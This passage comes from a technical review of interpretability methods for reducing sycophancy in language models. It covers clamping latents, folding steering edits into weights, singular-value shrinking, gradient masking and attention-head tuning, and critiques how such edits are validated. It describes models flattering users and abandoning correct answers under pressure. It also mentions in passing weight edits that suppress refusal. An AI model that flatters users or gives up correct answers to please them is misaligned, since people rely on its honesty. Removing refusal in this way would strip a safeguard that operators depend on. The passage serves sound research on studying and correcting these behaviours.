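| Best prompt against sycophancy | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Trait direction in the residual stream | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The best version of clamping matched the best prompt and scored 0.10 lower than the ordinary trait direction. If the spreads are standard deviations across scenarios, that gap is about two standard errors. This would be modest evidence if the researchers had planned only this comparison. It is weaker here because they tried five versions of clamping, and the other four did about as well as the trait direction or slightly worse. The results table also omits the unedited model's average, so we can't tell how much sycophancy any of these methods removed.

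The scores don't measure coherence either. In the paper's example of successful clamping, the user offers options A and B, and the model answers that it would rate the issue "more like C".

The selected latents are more relevant to flattery than this test suggests. Across the rewritten replies, their combined activation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, 0.71 with over-eagerness and 0.69 with positive sentiment, but only 0.03 with conforming to the user's beliefs. This fits the earlier finding that praise and agreement have separate directions. But the 50 scenarios mostly push the model towards agreement, and none of the three scored features is praise, so the edit might have reduced flattery considerably without this appearing in the score.

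The training examples were also far more extreme than the flattery users usually see. One of the most sycophantic replies begins "Dearest Supreme Being", and after just one rewrite the judge's average score for flattery was 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Latents that respond to such text may not respond to "great work" in an otherwise ordinary reply.

Like neurons, latents can have several functions, and these ones are not specific to flattery. An automatic process had earlier labelled them using general conversations. One latent that fired on lavish praise had the label "God's omnipresence and timeless nature", another label concerned lists of qualities in German and Russian, and a third concerned lozenges and throat care. The researchers relabelled the latents based on the flattering replies. Some of the old labels may have been wrong, but where they were right, clamping the latents would also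 affect text about theology or sore throats.

One latent, originally labelled "Academic analysis of narcissistic personality traits and ego", comes close to representing boasting. It fired on words such as "boastful", "conceited" and "self-important", but these came from the dismissive replies, where the model was criticising others for arrogance. The latent seems to represent the topic of boasting, so clamping it might make a model worse at discussing arrogance without making it more modest.

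Bohacek and colleagues also found that 32% of the residual stream's coordinates at layer 19, where they made their edits, had average values that rose or fell steadily across all seven degrees of sycophancy. A mask on a few coordinates would therefore miss most of the signal.

### Ablating a single latent

*No Matter Who You Are* reports a more targeted experiment on addressivity, the quality of being directed at someone. Addressivity might contribute to sycophancy because training teaches a model to satisfy whoever it is addressing. The researchers compared SAE latents when a model was replying to a user and when it was continuing a text, and selected the latent that differed most. They then set this latent to zero and measured how much this reduced a latent in a later layer associated with sycophantic answers.

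A value of 1 in the table means that the sycophancy latent fell to zero. A negative value means that it rose.

| Model | Judging the user's conduct | Responding to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.09 | −1.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 0.74 | −0.11 |

In the instruction-trained Llama model, removing one latent almost completely suppressed the other on both tasks. In the corresponding Gemma model, this worked on only one task, so an operator couldn't rely on it in a new model or situation.

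These figures measure activations, not the model's answers. The researchers found the sycophancy latent by comparing cases where the model sided with the user to cases where it didn't. In these tests, that meant comparing one fixed answer, such as "Yes", with another. In Llama, the latent is in the last layer, where activations largely determine the next token, so it may partly represent the word "Yes" instead of a tendency to please the user. Even if it does represent sycophancy, other parts of the network could also produce sycophantic answers, as the work on MLPs in Qwen2.5 72B suggests.

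The researchers did measure behaviour in their steering tests. In one, they added the direction of a latent that is more active when the model continues a text than when it answers someone. Before the edit, when a Reddit community had judged a user to be in the wrong, Llama validated that user 50 percentage points more often than people did. The edit cut this gap to 25 points. With random latents, the gap was about 46 points on a sample of 100 posts. Ratings of the model's general conversation hardly changed. But this edit was activation addition, so its success doesn't establish that ablating the addressivity latent would have the same effect.

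## Changing a few weights instead of the activations

Anyone who runs a model can leave out the code that edits its activations. A developer who wants the edit to stay can instead change the weights so that the model produces the edited activations without that code. For ACE and other affine edits, a short calculation gives the new weights. Other methods analyse a single matrix to find weights to shrink, or retrain a small share of the weights on examples.

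### Folding an edit into one module

A linear module multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$. The last step of an MLP, with its matrix $W_2$, is one example. Applying an affine edit $x \to Ax + q$ to the module's output gives

$$A(Wh + b) + q = (AW)\,h + (Ab + q)$$

The right-hand side is another linear module, with weights $AW$ and bias $Ab + q$. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) also covers an edit applied before the module, where the new weights are $WA$ and the new bias is $Wq + b$.

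For ACE, $A$ removes the component along $r$, and $q$ is $(\alpha_0 + \alpha)\,r$. Take the earlier example with $r$ = (3, 4) and $\alpha_0$ = 0.4, and suppose that a module without a bias doubles its first input and leaves the second alone. With a target of $\alpha$ = 0, its weights and bias become

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.48 \\ -0.96 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b' = (1.2,\ 1.6)$$

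The original module turns the input (3, 3) into the boastful activation (6, 3). The new one turns it into (3.6, −0.2), the same activation ACE produced earlier.

The edit can be folded into the weights wherever a single module, such as an MLP or attention head, produces the activation that the developer wants to edit. LEACE and MidSteer can be folded in the same way because they are also affine. An edit with a threshold can't be, because no single matrix can change only the activations that pass the threshold. A folded edit also applies at every token, so the developer can no longer restrict it to the reply.

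The constant $q$ has to go into a bias, because multiplying zero by a matrix always gives zero. Many recent models, including Llama, have no bias in these modules, so the developer would have to add one and check that the software running the model supports it.

Zhu and Khalili arrive at affine edits from a different starting point. They train a quadratic function to score how strongly an activation shows a trait, then move the activation in the direction that changes the score fastest. The slope of a quadratic is affine, so the edit folds into the weights. They prove that no smooth score other than a polynomial of degree two or less has this property. ACE belongs to this family, since it takes one full step up the score

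$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|r\|^2\,\big(\alpha(v) - \alpha\big)^2$$

which is highest when the trait is at its target level.

In their test on sycophancy, Zhu and Khalili measured the gap between the probabilities of a sycophantic answer and its alternative. Their best quadratic edit lowered this gap by 0.078, while contrastive activation addition lowered it by 0.040. Both effects are small. They tried the same four strength settings for each method, but the same setting can push activations much farther under one method than another, so part of the difference may come from a larger push.

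### Folding an edit into the residual stream

The residual stream is harder to edit this way because no single module produces it, and the part that carries over from one layer to the next doesn't pass through any weights. The solution is to edit everything the model adds to the stream.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list the matrices involved. They are the token embedding, which supplies each token's starting vector, and the output matrices of the attention part and the MLP in every layer. Projecting $r$ out of each one gives

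$$W' = PW, \qquad P = I - \frac{r\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2}$$

Any biases in these modules need the same projection. This is the weight version of directional ablation. To turn it into ACE, the developer adds the reference level once, at the start.

To see why once is enough, let $\kappa = \alpha_0 + \alpha$ be the number of copies of $r$ that ACE leaves in an activation. Suppose ACE has already reset the activation $h$, and the next part of the network adds an update $u$. Resetting the sum gives

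$$P(h + u) + \kappa r = (Ph + \kappa r) + Pu = h + Pu$$

The last step holds because resetting $h$ a second time changes nothing. After the first reset, ACE therefore only has to project each new update, and the edited matrices do that automatically. The developer makes the first reset in the embedding by projecting every token's vector and adding $\kappa r$ to it, which requires no new bias. A 32-layer model makes 64 updates, so adding $\kappa r$ to each of them as well would leave the stream with 65 times the intended amount.

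Some models reuse the embedding matrix at the end to score possible next tokens. These models need a separate, unedited copy for scoring, or the projection will also change the scores directly.

The derivation shows that the weight edit is equivalent to running ACE after every update in the network, not at just one layer. If ACE edits only layer 15, the layers before it still read their normal amount of $r$, and the layers after it can write more. Reproducing this in the weights would require early matrices to write $r$ to some later layers but not others. Marshall and colleagues tested ACE at one layer, so their results may not carry over to the weight version.

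The weight version also needs one direction for the whole network, whereas researchers usually estimate a separate one at each layer. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared the two options for a direction associated with pain. When the researchers projected a single direction out of every writing matrix, the component along it fell to zero at every layer. When they projected out a different direction at each layer, it fell by only about 40%, because the directions they removed did not match the one they measured. If an activation lies along one direction, projecting out another at an angle $\theta$ to it reduces the component along the first by a fraction $\cos^2\theta$, so a cosine of 0.63 would produce a 40% drop.

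A single constant may not suit every layer either. Suppose plain replies contain, on average, 0.4 copies of $r$ at layer 15 but 1.0 at layer 25. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.4 would match that average at layer 15 but fall 0.6 short of it at layer 25. The developer could correct this by adding $0.6r$ through a bias between the two layers.

### Where the equivalence breaks

Some models, such as Gemma 2, normalise the output of each block before adding it to the stream. The normalisation divides the output by its overall size, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. The scaling can reintroduce $r$. Suppose the projected output is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to $r$ = (3, 4), and the scales are 1 and 2. If we ignore the division, which affects both coordinates equally, the result is (4, −6). Its dot product with $r$ is −12, so it contains −12/25 = −0.48 copies of $r$.

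The developer can't fix this by changing the scales. As Zhu and Khalili point out, the scales can absorb only an edit that treats each coordinate separately, and a projection mixes coordinates. The developer could instead multiply each coordinate of $r$ by its scale, which gives (3, 8), and project out that direction before the normalisation. The final output then has no component along $r$, but other parts of it change and the normalisation divides by a different number, so the result still differs from a projection after the normalisation. Even without this step, the leftover component may be small in practice, since Gemma 2 is among the models that Tagliabue and colleagues edited, and it is easy to measure at each layer.

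Partial edits are another exception. Glass and colleagues describe a weaker version that removes only a fraction $a$ of the component along $r$ from each matrix. With $a$ = 0.5, each matrix writes half as much along $r$ as before. An activation edit that halves the component along $r$ at every layer has a much larger effect, because it halves the first layer's contribution again at each later layer. After ten halvings, less than 0.1% is left. Full projection doesn't compound in this way, because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once.

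The strength of the edit can also vary by component. *Steer2Edit* (2026) starts from a steering vector and calculates, without training, an update of the form $\lambda\,u\,k^\top$ for each component. The update responds to inputs along $k$ and writes along $u$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The projection above also has this form, with $u = r$ and $k = W^\top r$, but it removes $r$ completely from every component.

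### Whether the edit survives further training

A weight edit lasts only until someone trains the model again. Glass and colleagues tested this in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They suppressed refusal in one set of edits and strengthened a direction for brevity in another, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data.

Brevity is the closer comparison with flattery, since both are matters of style. On requests for a short summary, the edit cut the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The average was 68.6 tokens after fine-tuning on example answers and 59.4 after training with a reward model. But the results behind the first of these averages differed widely between models. Three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3 14B kept 29% of it, and SOLAR 10.7B lost all of it.

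Refusal was less stable. Fine-tuning on example answers removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, even though only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. Across all the experiments, training restored an average of only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models were apparently producing the behaviour in another way.

Flattery could return in the same way. If a developer projects out a praise direction and later trains the model on users' ratings, as OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model may learn to flatter through other directions. The developer would not detect this by checking that the edit is still in the weights.

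### Shrinking one direction of one matrix

Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, does not estimate a trait direction at all. The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i\,w_i^\top$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $w_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The dominant part is the one with the largest singular value. Shrinking it by a fraction $\beta$ gives

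$$W' = W - \beta\,s_1\,u_1\,w_1^\top$$

For example, suppose a matrix triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. With $\beta$ = 0.5, it multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5, so the input (1, 1) produces (1.5, 1) instead of (3, 1).

Noël applied this kind of edit to one MLP matrix in each of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, shrinking the dominant part steadily lowered the rate at which the model chose the sycophantic answer. A companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Enlarging the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs, which is good evidence that this part affects the behaviour.

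The method chooses which layer to edit using a signal-to-noise ratio calculated from the weights alone. The same ratio limits how strong the edit can safely be, and stronger edits affected the model's other abilities unpredictably. In Gemma 4 E2B, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. It failed in only one of the eleven models, Mistral 7B v0.3. Noël had predicted this failure because the model's singular values did not indicate one dominant location. The result is encouraging, but one correct prediction is limited evidence that singular values can predict when the edit will fail.

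The result is surprising given the evidence that sycophancy involves many parts of the network. Both findings can be true, because one matrix may strongly influence a behaviour that other components also affect. The edit's other effects are harder to determine, because the dominant part of a matrix is whatever that matrix amplifies most, and nothing in the calculation ties it to sycophancy. Noël's tests concern agreement with users' beliefs, so they don't show whether the same edit would reduce praise.

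Sparse autoencoders offer another way to choose which weights to shrink. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the activations just before the last layer of an image classifier, then permanently rescaled the weights of that layer:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \gamma\,|d_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects coordinate $j$ to class $i$, $d_j$ is the chosen latent's weight on that coordinate, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the edit. Suppressing a latent for churches reduced the classifier's accuracy on churches almost to zero, with little effect on other classes. Flovik also calculates how large $\gamma$ must be to cancel a class's score, which indicates how heavily the classifier relies on that latent. However, a language model's last layer scores tokens, and no single token stands for flattery.

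### Training only selected weights

The remaining methods retrain a small part of the model. Training normally moves every weight against the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient masking multiplies most of the gradient by zero:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla L)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $M$ contains a one for each weight that may change and a zero for every other. Unlike activation masking, this method leaves all the neurons active when the model runs. Training can adjust the selected weights in either direction.

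*A Few Bad Neurons* used this method to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect sycophancy from sparse autoencoder latents at several layers. They then translated the classifier's weights back into the model's coordinates and kept the coordinates with the largest weights, which were 3.2% of the total in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model.

The paper calls these units MLP neurons, but it lists one score for each coordinate of the MLP's input. So the units appear to be coordinates of the MLP's input and output vectors, not neurons in its hidden layer. For each selected coordinate, training could change the weights applied to it at the input and the weights used to compute it at the output.

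The training examples paired misleading prompts with accurate replies. In one prompt, the user claims that an expert panel has linked the German artists of Die Brücke to Impressionism and asks the model to respect that conclusion. The reply should still name Expressionism. Training also penalized departures from the original model's predictions, to limit side effects.

The mask may not have kept the other weights completely fixed. The researchers used the optimiser AdamW with weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight in a matrix regardless of its gradient. Unless their code exempted the unselected weights, those would have shrunk too.

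The table shows how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's view. The questions come from a survey of language researchers (NLP), a survey of philosophers (PHIL) and a political quiz (POLI). The "plain classifier" rows show results for a version that selects coordinates using the model's ordinary activations instead of latents. Pinpoint tuning, a method from another team, trains selected attention heads.

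| Model and method | NLP | PHIL | POLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 91.26% | 90.35% | 50.22% |
| Gradient masking, latents | 50.00% | 50.15% | 79.60% |
| Gradient masking, plain classifier | 50.32% | 53.98% | 86.41% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.81% | 90.41% | 50.12% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 98.59% | 98.71% | 74.20% |
| Gradient masking, latents | 83.36% | 60.81% | 86.13% |
| Gradient masking, plain classifier | 79.88% | 69.56% | 92.18% |
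| Pinpoint tuning | 98.69% | 99.34% | 73.95% |

Gradient masking greatly reduced agreement on two of the three sets in the smaller model, but reduced it less consistently in the larger one. Agreement on political questions rose in both models, although the paper's text describes a decrease on all three sets. On other tests, the edited models shifted their positions less to mirror the user's, but they scored higher for accepting delusional statements, from 2.90 to 3.30 in the smaller model and from 3.00 to 3.43 in the larger.

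The choice of coordinates may not matter much. The two classifiers produced very different weights, but training the coordinates each one selected had broadly similar effects. Training a random set of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

### Why 50% may mean indifference

The drop from 91.26% to 50.00% is not enough to show success, because a model can score 50% on two-option questions for several reasons. Suppose the user favours option A in half of the questions and option B in the other half. A model that ignores the user's view and follows its own firm opinions will match the user about half the time, but so will a model that answers at random or always picks A. Only the first model has become more independent, while the other two have stopped responding to the question.

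The model may have a fixed preference for one letter, as Gemma 2 27B did in Kelkar and colleagues' tests. To rule this out, researchers could ask each question again with the options in reverse order, and once more with a user who holds the opposite view. A model with its own opinion would choose the same answer each time, even when the answer's letter changed.

Indifference doesn't explain the rise to 79.60% on political questions, unless the user's answer was usually the same letter. If Noël's questions had two options, indifference can't explain the largest of his reductions either, because a drop of 77 points leaves a model at 23% or lower, well below chance. A drop of 31 points could leave it near 50%, so the smaller reductions need the same check.

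### Pinpoint tuning of attention heads

Chen, Huang and colleagues (*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, 2024) selected weights by their effect on the model's output. They studied what happens after a model answers a question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One at a time, they replaced each attention head's output with the output it gave when the user instead expressed agreement, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes, I'm sure". Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

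The researchers then trained only the most influential heads. In Llama 2 13B, there were 64 of these, containing about 1.3% of the model's weights. The training conversations taught the model to defend correct answers and apologise for wrong ones. The table compares this method with training all the weights on the same data and with LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the model's matrices.

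| Llama 2 13B | Original | All weights | 64 heads | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stood by its answer without apologising | 0.08% | 61.55% | 71.92% | 70.04% |
| Kept its answer when it was correct | 18.89% | 84.06% | 86.72% | 79.66% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 33.89% | 25.32% | 35.48% | 37.91% |

Training the selected heads reduced sycophancy as much as training everything, without the loss of mathematical ability. Most of the benefit did not depend on which heads were trained. With 64 random heads, the model kept 74.05% of its correct answers on average, about four fifths of the improvement from the selected heads, though the results were less consistent. LoRA, which did not target particular heads, preserved mathematical ability at least as well.

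Pinpoint tuning did little to stop the model from agreeing with users' opinions. On the same three sets of questions that *A Few Bad Neurons* later used, it lowered Llama 2 13B's average rate of agreement with the user only from 83.46% to 81.29%. Training all the weights lowered it only to 80.73%, so the limited training data are a more likely cause than the choice of heads. The model had learned to stand by its answers under pressure, which doesn't require it to ignore an opinion the user states at the start.

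The comparison between pinpoint tuning and gradient masking in *A Few Bad Neurons* may reflect the training data more than any difference between attention heads and MLP coordinates. Pinpoint tuning barely changed Gemma's agreement with users, but the researchers trained the model for this test on conversations about changing answers, which they had generated with a Llama model. For gradient masking, they used examples in which the user introduces a false belief before the model has answered. Training the selected heads and the selected coordinates on the same conversations, alongside random selections of the same size, would separate the two explanations.

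## How to tell that an edit removed the trait and nothing else

After gradient masking, a small Gemma model sided with users about half the time on two sets of questions. It may have become independent of users' views, or its answers may have stopped depending on the questions. Showing that an edit removed a trait and nothing else requires separate evidence for three claims. The first, prediction, is that the amount of the trait direction in an activation indicates whether the model has the trait, even on examples not used to estimate the direction. The second, control, is that changing this amount changes the behaviour more than an arbitrary change of the same size does. The third, selectivity, is that the edit preserves the model's other behaviour.

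### Why a classifier can succeed where an edit fails

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates carry information about flattery. Later layers use the first to produce compliments and don't use the second. The coordinates average (0, 0) for plain replies and (1, 4) for flattering ones. In both groups, the standard deviation is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second.

The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its gap divided by its variance, which gives (1, 16). It is right more than 99.9% of the time, almost entirely because of the second coordinate. If we use those weights as a steering direction, we can give the average flattering reply the same score as a plain one by subtracting 0.253 times (1, 16). This moves the average from (1, 4) to (0.75, −0.05). The classifier now detects no flattery, but the first coordinate, which produces the compliments, has lost only a quarter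 of its excess.

Subtracting the difference in means, (1, 4), would have brought both coordinates to zero. But that edit can also fail, for example if an attention head in a later layer adds the flattery back.

Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B along the weights of a nearly perfect residual-stream classifier. This raised the model's accuracy after the user's challenge only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering attention heads raised it to 53.6%. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports the explanation in the example. When it restricted classifiers to directions with a large effect on later computation, their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially and often matched steering with the difference in means. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a classifier for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder latents. Ablating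 the latents closest to the classifier's direction flipped the model's behaviour about a third as often as ablating latents chosen partly by how active they were.

A model may be using a direction even if an edit along it fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering did not correct a medical model's errors, but erasing the same signal with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using the direction.

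### A direction that disappeared under testing

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran an unusually strict test of whether a direction predicts when a model will give in to pressure. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or other people's opinions. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. They looked for a direction that predicted this switch at the last token before the second answer. To keep the direction from reflecting the topic, they compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question.

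In a pilot with 52 conversations, the difference in means separated the two outcomes in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.81. But this was overfitting. Each activation contributes to its own group's average, so it tends to fall on that group's side of the direction even if the labels are meaningless. For pure noise spread evenly over $d$ independent coordinates, with $n$ examples per group, the two groups end up about

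$$\sqrt{2d/n}$$

standard deviations apart. With Qwen's 1,536 coordinates and 26 examples per group, that is almost 11 standard deviations. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller, but it can still produce a convincing result from nothing.

To validate the direction, the researchers left out one question at a time, estimated the direction from the rest, and scored the conversations about the missing question. They left out whole questions rather than single conversations because conversations about the same question are nearly identical. They also shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis to measure the AUROC the method produces from meaningless labels. As a positive control, they ran the same analysis on a difference that certainly existed, whether the prompt contained a challenge. They set the pass mark in advance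 at an AUROC of at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the examples used to estimate the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On left-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Two standard deviations above the shuffled average | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model passed. Qwen's 0.582 is just above the shuffled threshold, but it is the best result from 28 layers. The best of 28 layers should exceed 0.5 somewhat even by chance, but the shuffled runs averaged only 0.504, so the threshold apparently doesn't account for choosing the best layer.

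The positive control's perfect score shows that the code works, but not that it would find a subtle direction, because a prompt's length and format make it obvious whether the prompt contains an extra message. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have exceeded the shuffled thresholds.

The result concerns one linear direction, at one token, in two very small models. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated false from genuine agreement far better in larger models, but they recorded activations from replies that already contained the behaviour, and recognising a sycophantic reply is easier than predicting one. The small-model result still justifies doubt about any direction supported only by the examples used to find it, particularly if there were only a few dozen.

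Aamir and Bin Adil never tested an edit because they planned to do so only if the direction passed an earlier test, and it didn't. Their shuffled labels are a control for how well a direction predicts the trait. Testing whether steering along that direction changes the trait also requires steering along other directions for comparison, since Kelkar and colleagues found that even random vectors lowered sycophancy in Qwen3 32B. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared real directions with three controls in four models: random directions of the same length, directions estimated from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The last control is especially useful because a model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others of equal length. The real directions clearly outperformed all three controls across a set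 of behaviours that included sycophancy.

### Which components build a trait vector and carry its effect

An edit can control a trait even if the model normally produces it another way. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) investigated this in Qwen2.5 7B by tracing the connections between its attention blocks and MLPs. A circuit is a subset of these connections. For each trait vector, the study looked for a reconstruction circuit, which builds up the amount of the vector in earlier layers, and a transmission circuit, which carries the effect of steering through later layers to the output.

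They measured how faithful a circuit $C$ is with

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

Here $m$ is the quantity the circuit should reproduce, such as the amount of the vector. Its value is $m_1$ in a clean run, which has the effect, and $m_0$ in a corrupt run, which lacks it. Its value is $m_C$ in a run that uses clean activations inside the circuit and corrupt ones everywhere else. The researchers called a circuit faithful if $F$ reached 85%.

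| Circuit | Connections used | Connections available | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 260,956 | 98.8% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 194,117 | 87.1% |
| Sycophancy in the prompt, reconstruction | 16,451 | 260,956 | 101.3% |
| Sycophancy in the reply, reconstruction | 14,656 | 471,191 | 77.1% |
| Sycophancy in the reply, transmission | 2,998 | 70,157 | 91.6% |

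Steering against sycophancy lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and it works through a compact set of 2,998 connections. When the effect could travel only through those connections, the score was 39.4, compared with 79.7 when it could travel only through a random circuit. But the researchers found no comparably small circuit that builds the sycophancy vector.

They also measured how much of the trait passes through the vector. They told the model to be sycophantic and recorded how much more probable a stored sycophantic answer was than a normal one, using the average log-probability per token. They then replaced parts of the layer-20 activation with values from a matching run in which the instruction was not to be sycophantic. For the component along the unit vector $v$, the replacement is

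$$h' = h^{+} + v\,v^\top(h^{-} - h^{+})$$

where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the activations from the sycophantic and non-sycophantic runs. This is very close to ACE, which sets the same component to an average value instead of a matched one. The preferences in the middle three rows below follow from the published percentages.

| Part replaced | Preference for the sycophantic answer | Share of the effect removed |
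|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.251 | 0% |
| Component along the vector | 0.133 | 29.7% |
| Everything except that component | 0.058 | 48.5% |
| Whole activation | −0.070 | 80.8% |
| The instruction itself | −0.146 | 100% |

Setting the component to its natural non-sycophantic value left the sycophantic answer more probable than the normal one. For refusal, restoring one component recovered 94.2% of the signal that the researchers had removed by ablating connections. The two tests differ, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to expect ACE to do less for sycophancy than it did for refusal.

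Activation addition can partly compensate by overshooting. In a test on 300 questions, the researchers moved each component by twice the natural gap. Applying the layer-20 vector during the reply closed 21.0% of the gap in behaviour between the two instructions. Applying a layer-15 vector to the prompt closed 54.5%, and doing both closed 74.9%.

Much of the behaviour seems to bypass the reply vector. Ablating 50 influential connections lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating random connections lowered it only to 72.0. Yet the 50 influential connections reconstructed only 8.7% of the difference along the vector. These results come from one model following instructions, and spontaneous flattery might depend more or less on the vector.

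### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

An edit could stop a model from giving in simply by making it stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measured two behaviours. Unsupported yielding means abandoning a right answer when the user objects without offering evidence. Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after seeing good evidence. In their examples, a model that correctly called Brendan Canty a musician switches to "poet" when the user expresses doubt, and a model that credited a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky changes its answer to Max Bruch after reading a reference note. The rates are

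$$R_{\mathrm{UY}} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{right first answers}}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RU}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the models' average yielding rates ranged from 17.1% to 73.6%, and their average updating rates ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%.

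The researchers then trained each model to resist pressure, using pairs of better and worse replies. Yielding fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, updating also fell, either when the evidence came as a reference note or when the user presented it as their own view. Some of these losses were three points or less. But in Llama 3.1 8B, on a fact-checking task, yielding fell by 32.9 points, which would have looked like a success if nothing else had been measured, while updating fell by 53.7 points with a reference note and 48.9 with the user's own claim.

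*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a similar pattern in much stronger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time and one suggested by a source described as reliable 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic partly because it changes its answers less in general. Prompts and steering against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones. A high correlation doesn't mean the declines were equal, since one could be consistently twice as large as the other. Setting a tiny group of weights that supported sycophancy to zero also weakened the model's response to corrections from reliable sources, while its other abilities stayed largely intact.

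To find the cause, Ma and colleagues ranked each model's neurons and attention heads by their estimated effect on the odds of the right answer, once for yielding and once for updating. On TruthfulQA, the top-50 lists for the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 neurons and 26 to 35 heads, depending on the model, whereas chance would give almost no overlap. The directions for the two behaviours had average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84.

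These figures probably exaggerate the overlap between the behaviours themselves. Both directions measure the shift caused by adding a second message to a conversation, so both include how the model processes any second message. Aamir and Bin Adil could detect perfectly whether there was one. If this shared part made up 60% of each shift's squared length, it could produce a cosine of 0.6 by itself. The yielding direction is also averaged over every case with pressure, including those where the model held firm, so it represents being challenged more than giving in. The behavioural results and the weight experiment by Shapira and colleagues are stronger evidence of a real connection.

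### Steering along only the part that differs

If two directions overlap, a researcher can remove from each one the part that lies along the other. With $y$ for yielding and $u$ for updating, the orthogonalised directions are

$$y^\perp = y - \mathrm{proj}_u(y), \qquad u^\perp = u - \mathrm{proj}_y(u)$$

If $y$ = (5, 0) and $u$ = (3, 4), both have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so the cosine is 0.6. The projection of $y$ onto $u$ is 0.6 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4), and subtracting it from $y$ gives $y^\perp$ = (3.2, −2.4). The projection of $u$ onto $y$ is (3, 0), so $u^\perp$ = (0, 4).

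| Change to the activation | Yielding level | Updating level |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract $y$ | −1 | −0.6 |
| Subtract $y^\perp$ | −0.64 | 0 |
| Add $u^\perp$ | 0 | +0.64 |
| Subtract $y^\perp$ and add $u^\perp$ | −0.64 | +0.64 |

Subtracting $y^\perp$ spares updating but lowers yielding by less. ACE can make the same correction. To set the yielding level to $\alpha$ without changing the updating level, the edit becomes

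$$v' = v + \frac{\alpha - \alpha(v)}{1 - \cos^2\theta}\,y^\perp$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $y$ and $u$. In the example, the factor in front of $y^\perp$ grows by 1/0.64, or about 1.56, which makes up for the weaker effect.

Ma and colleagues tested orthogonalised activation addition on TruthfulQA, in 36 combinations of model, location and goal. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved with both kinds of evidence. Orthogonalisation increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 overall. The count rose from 0 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the best setting for Gemma 3 4B did not use orthogonalisation.

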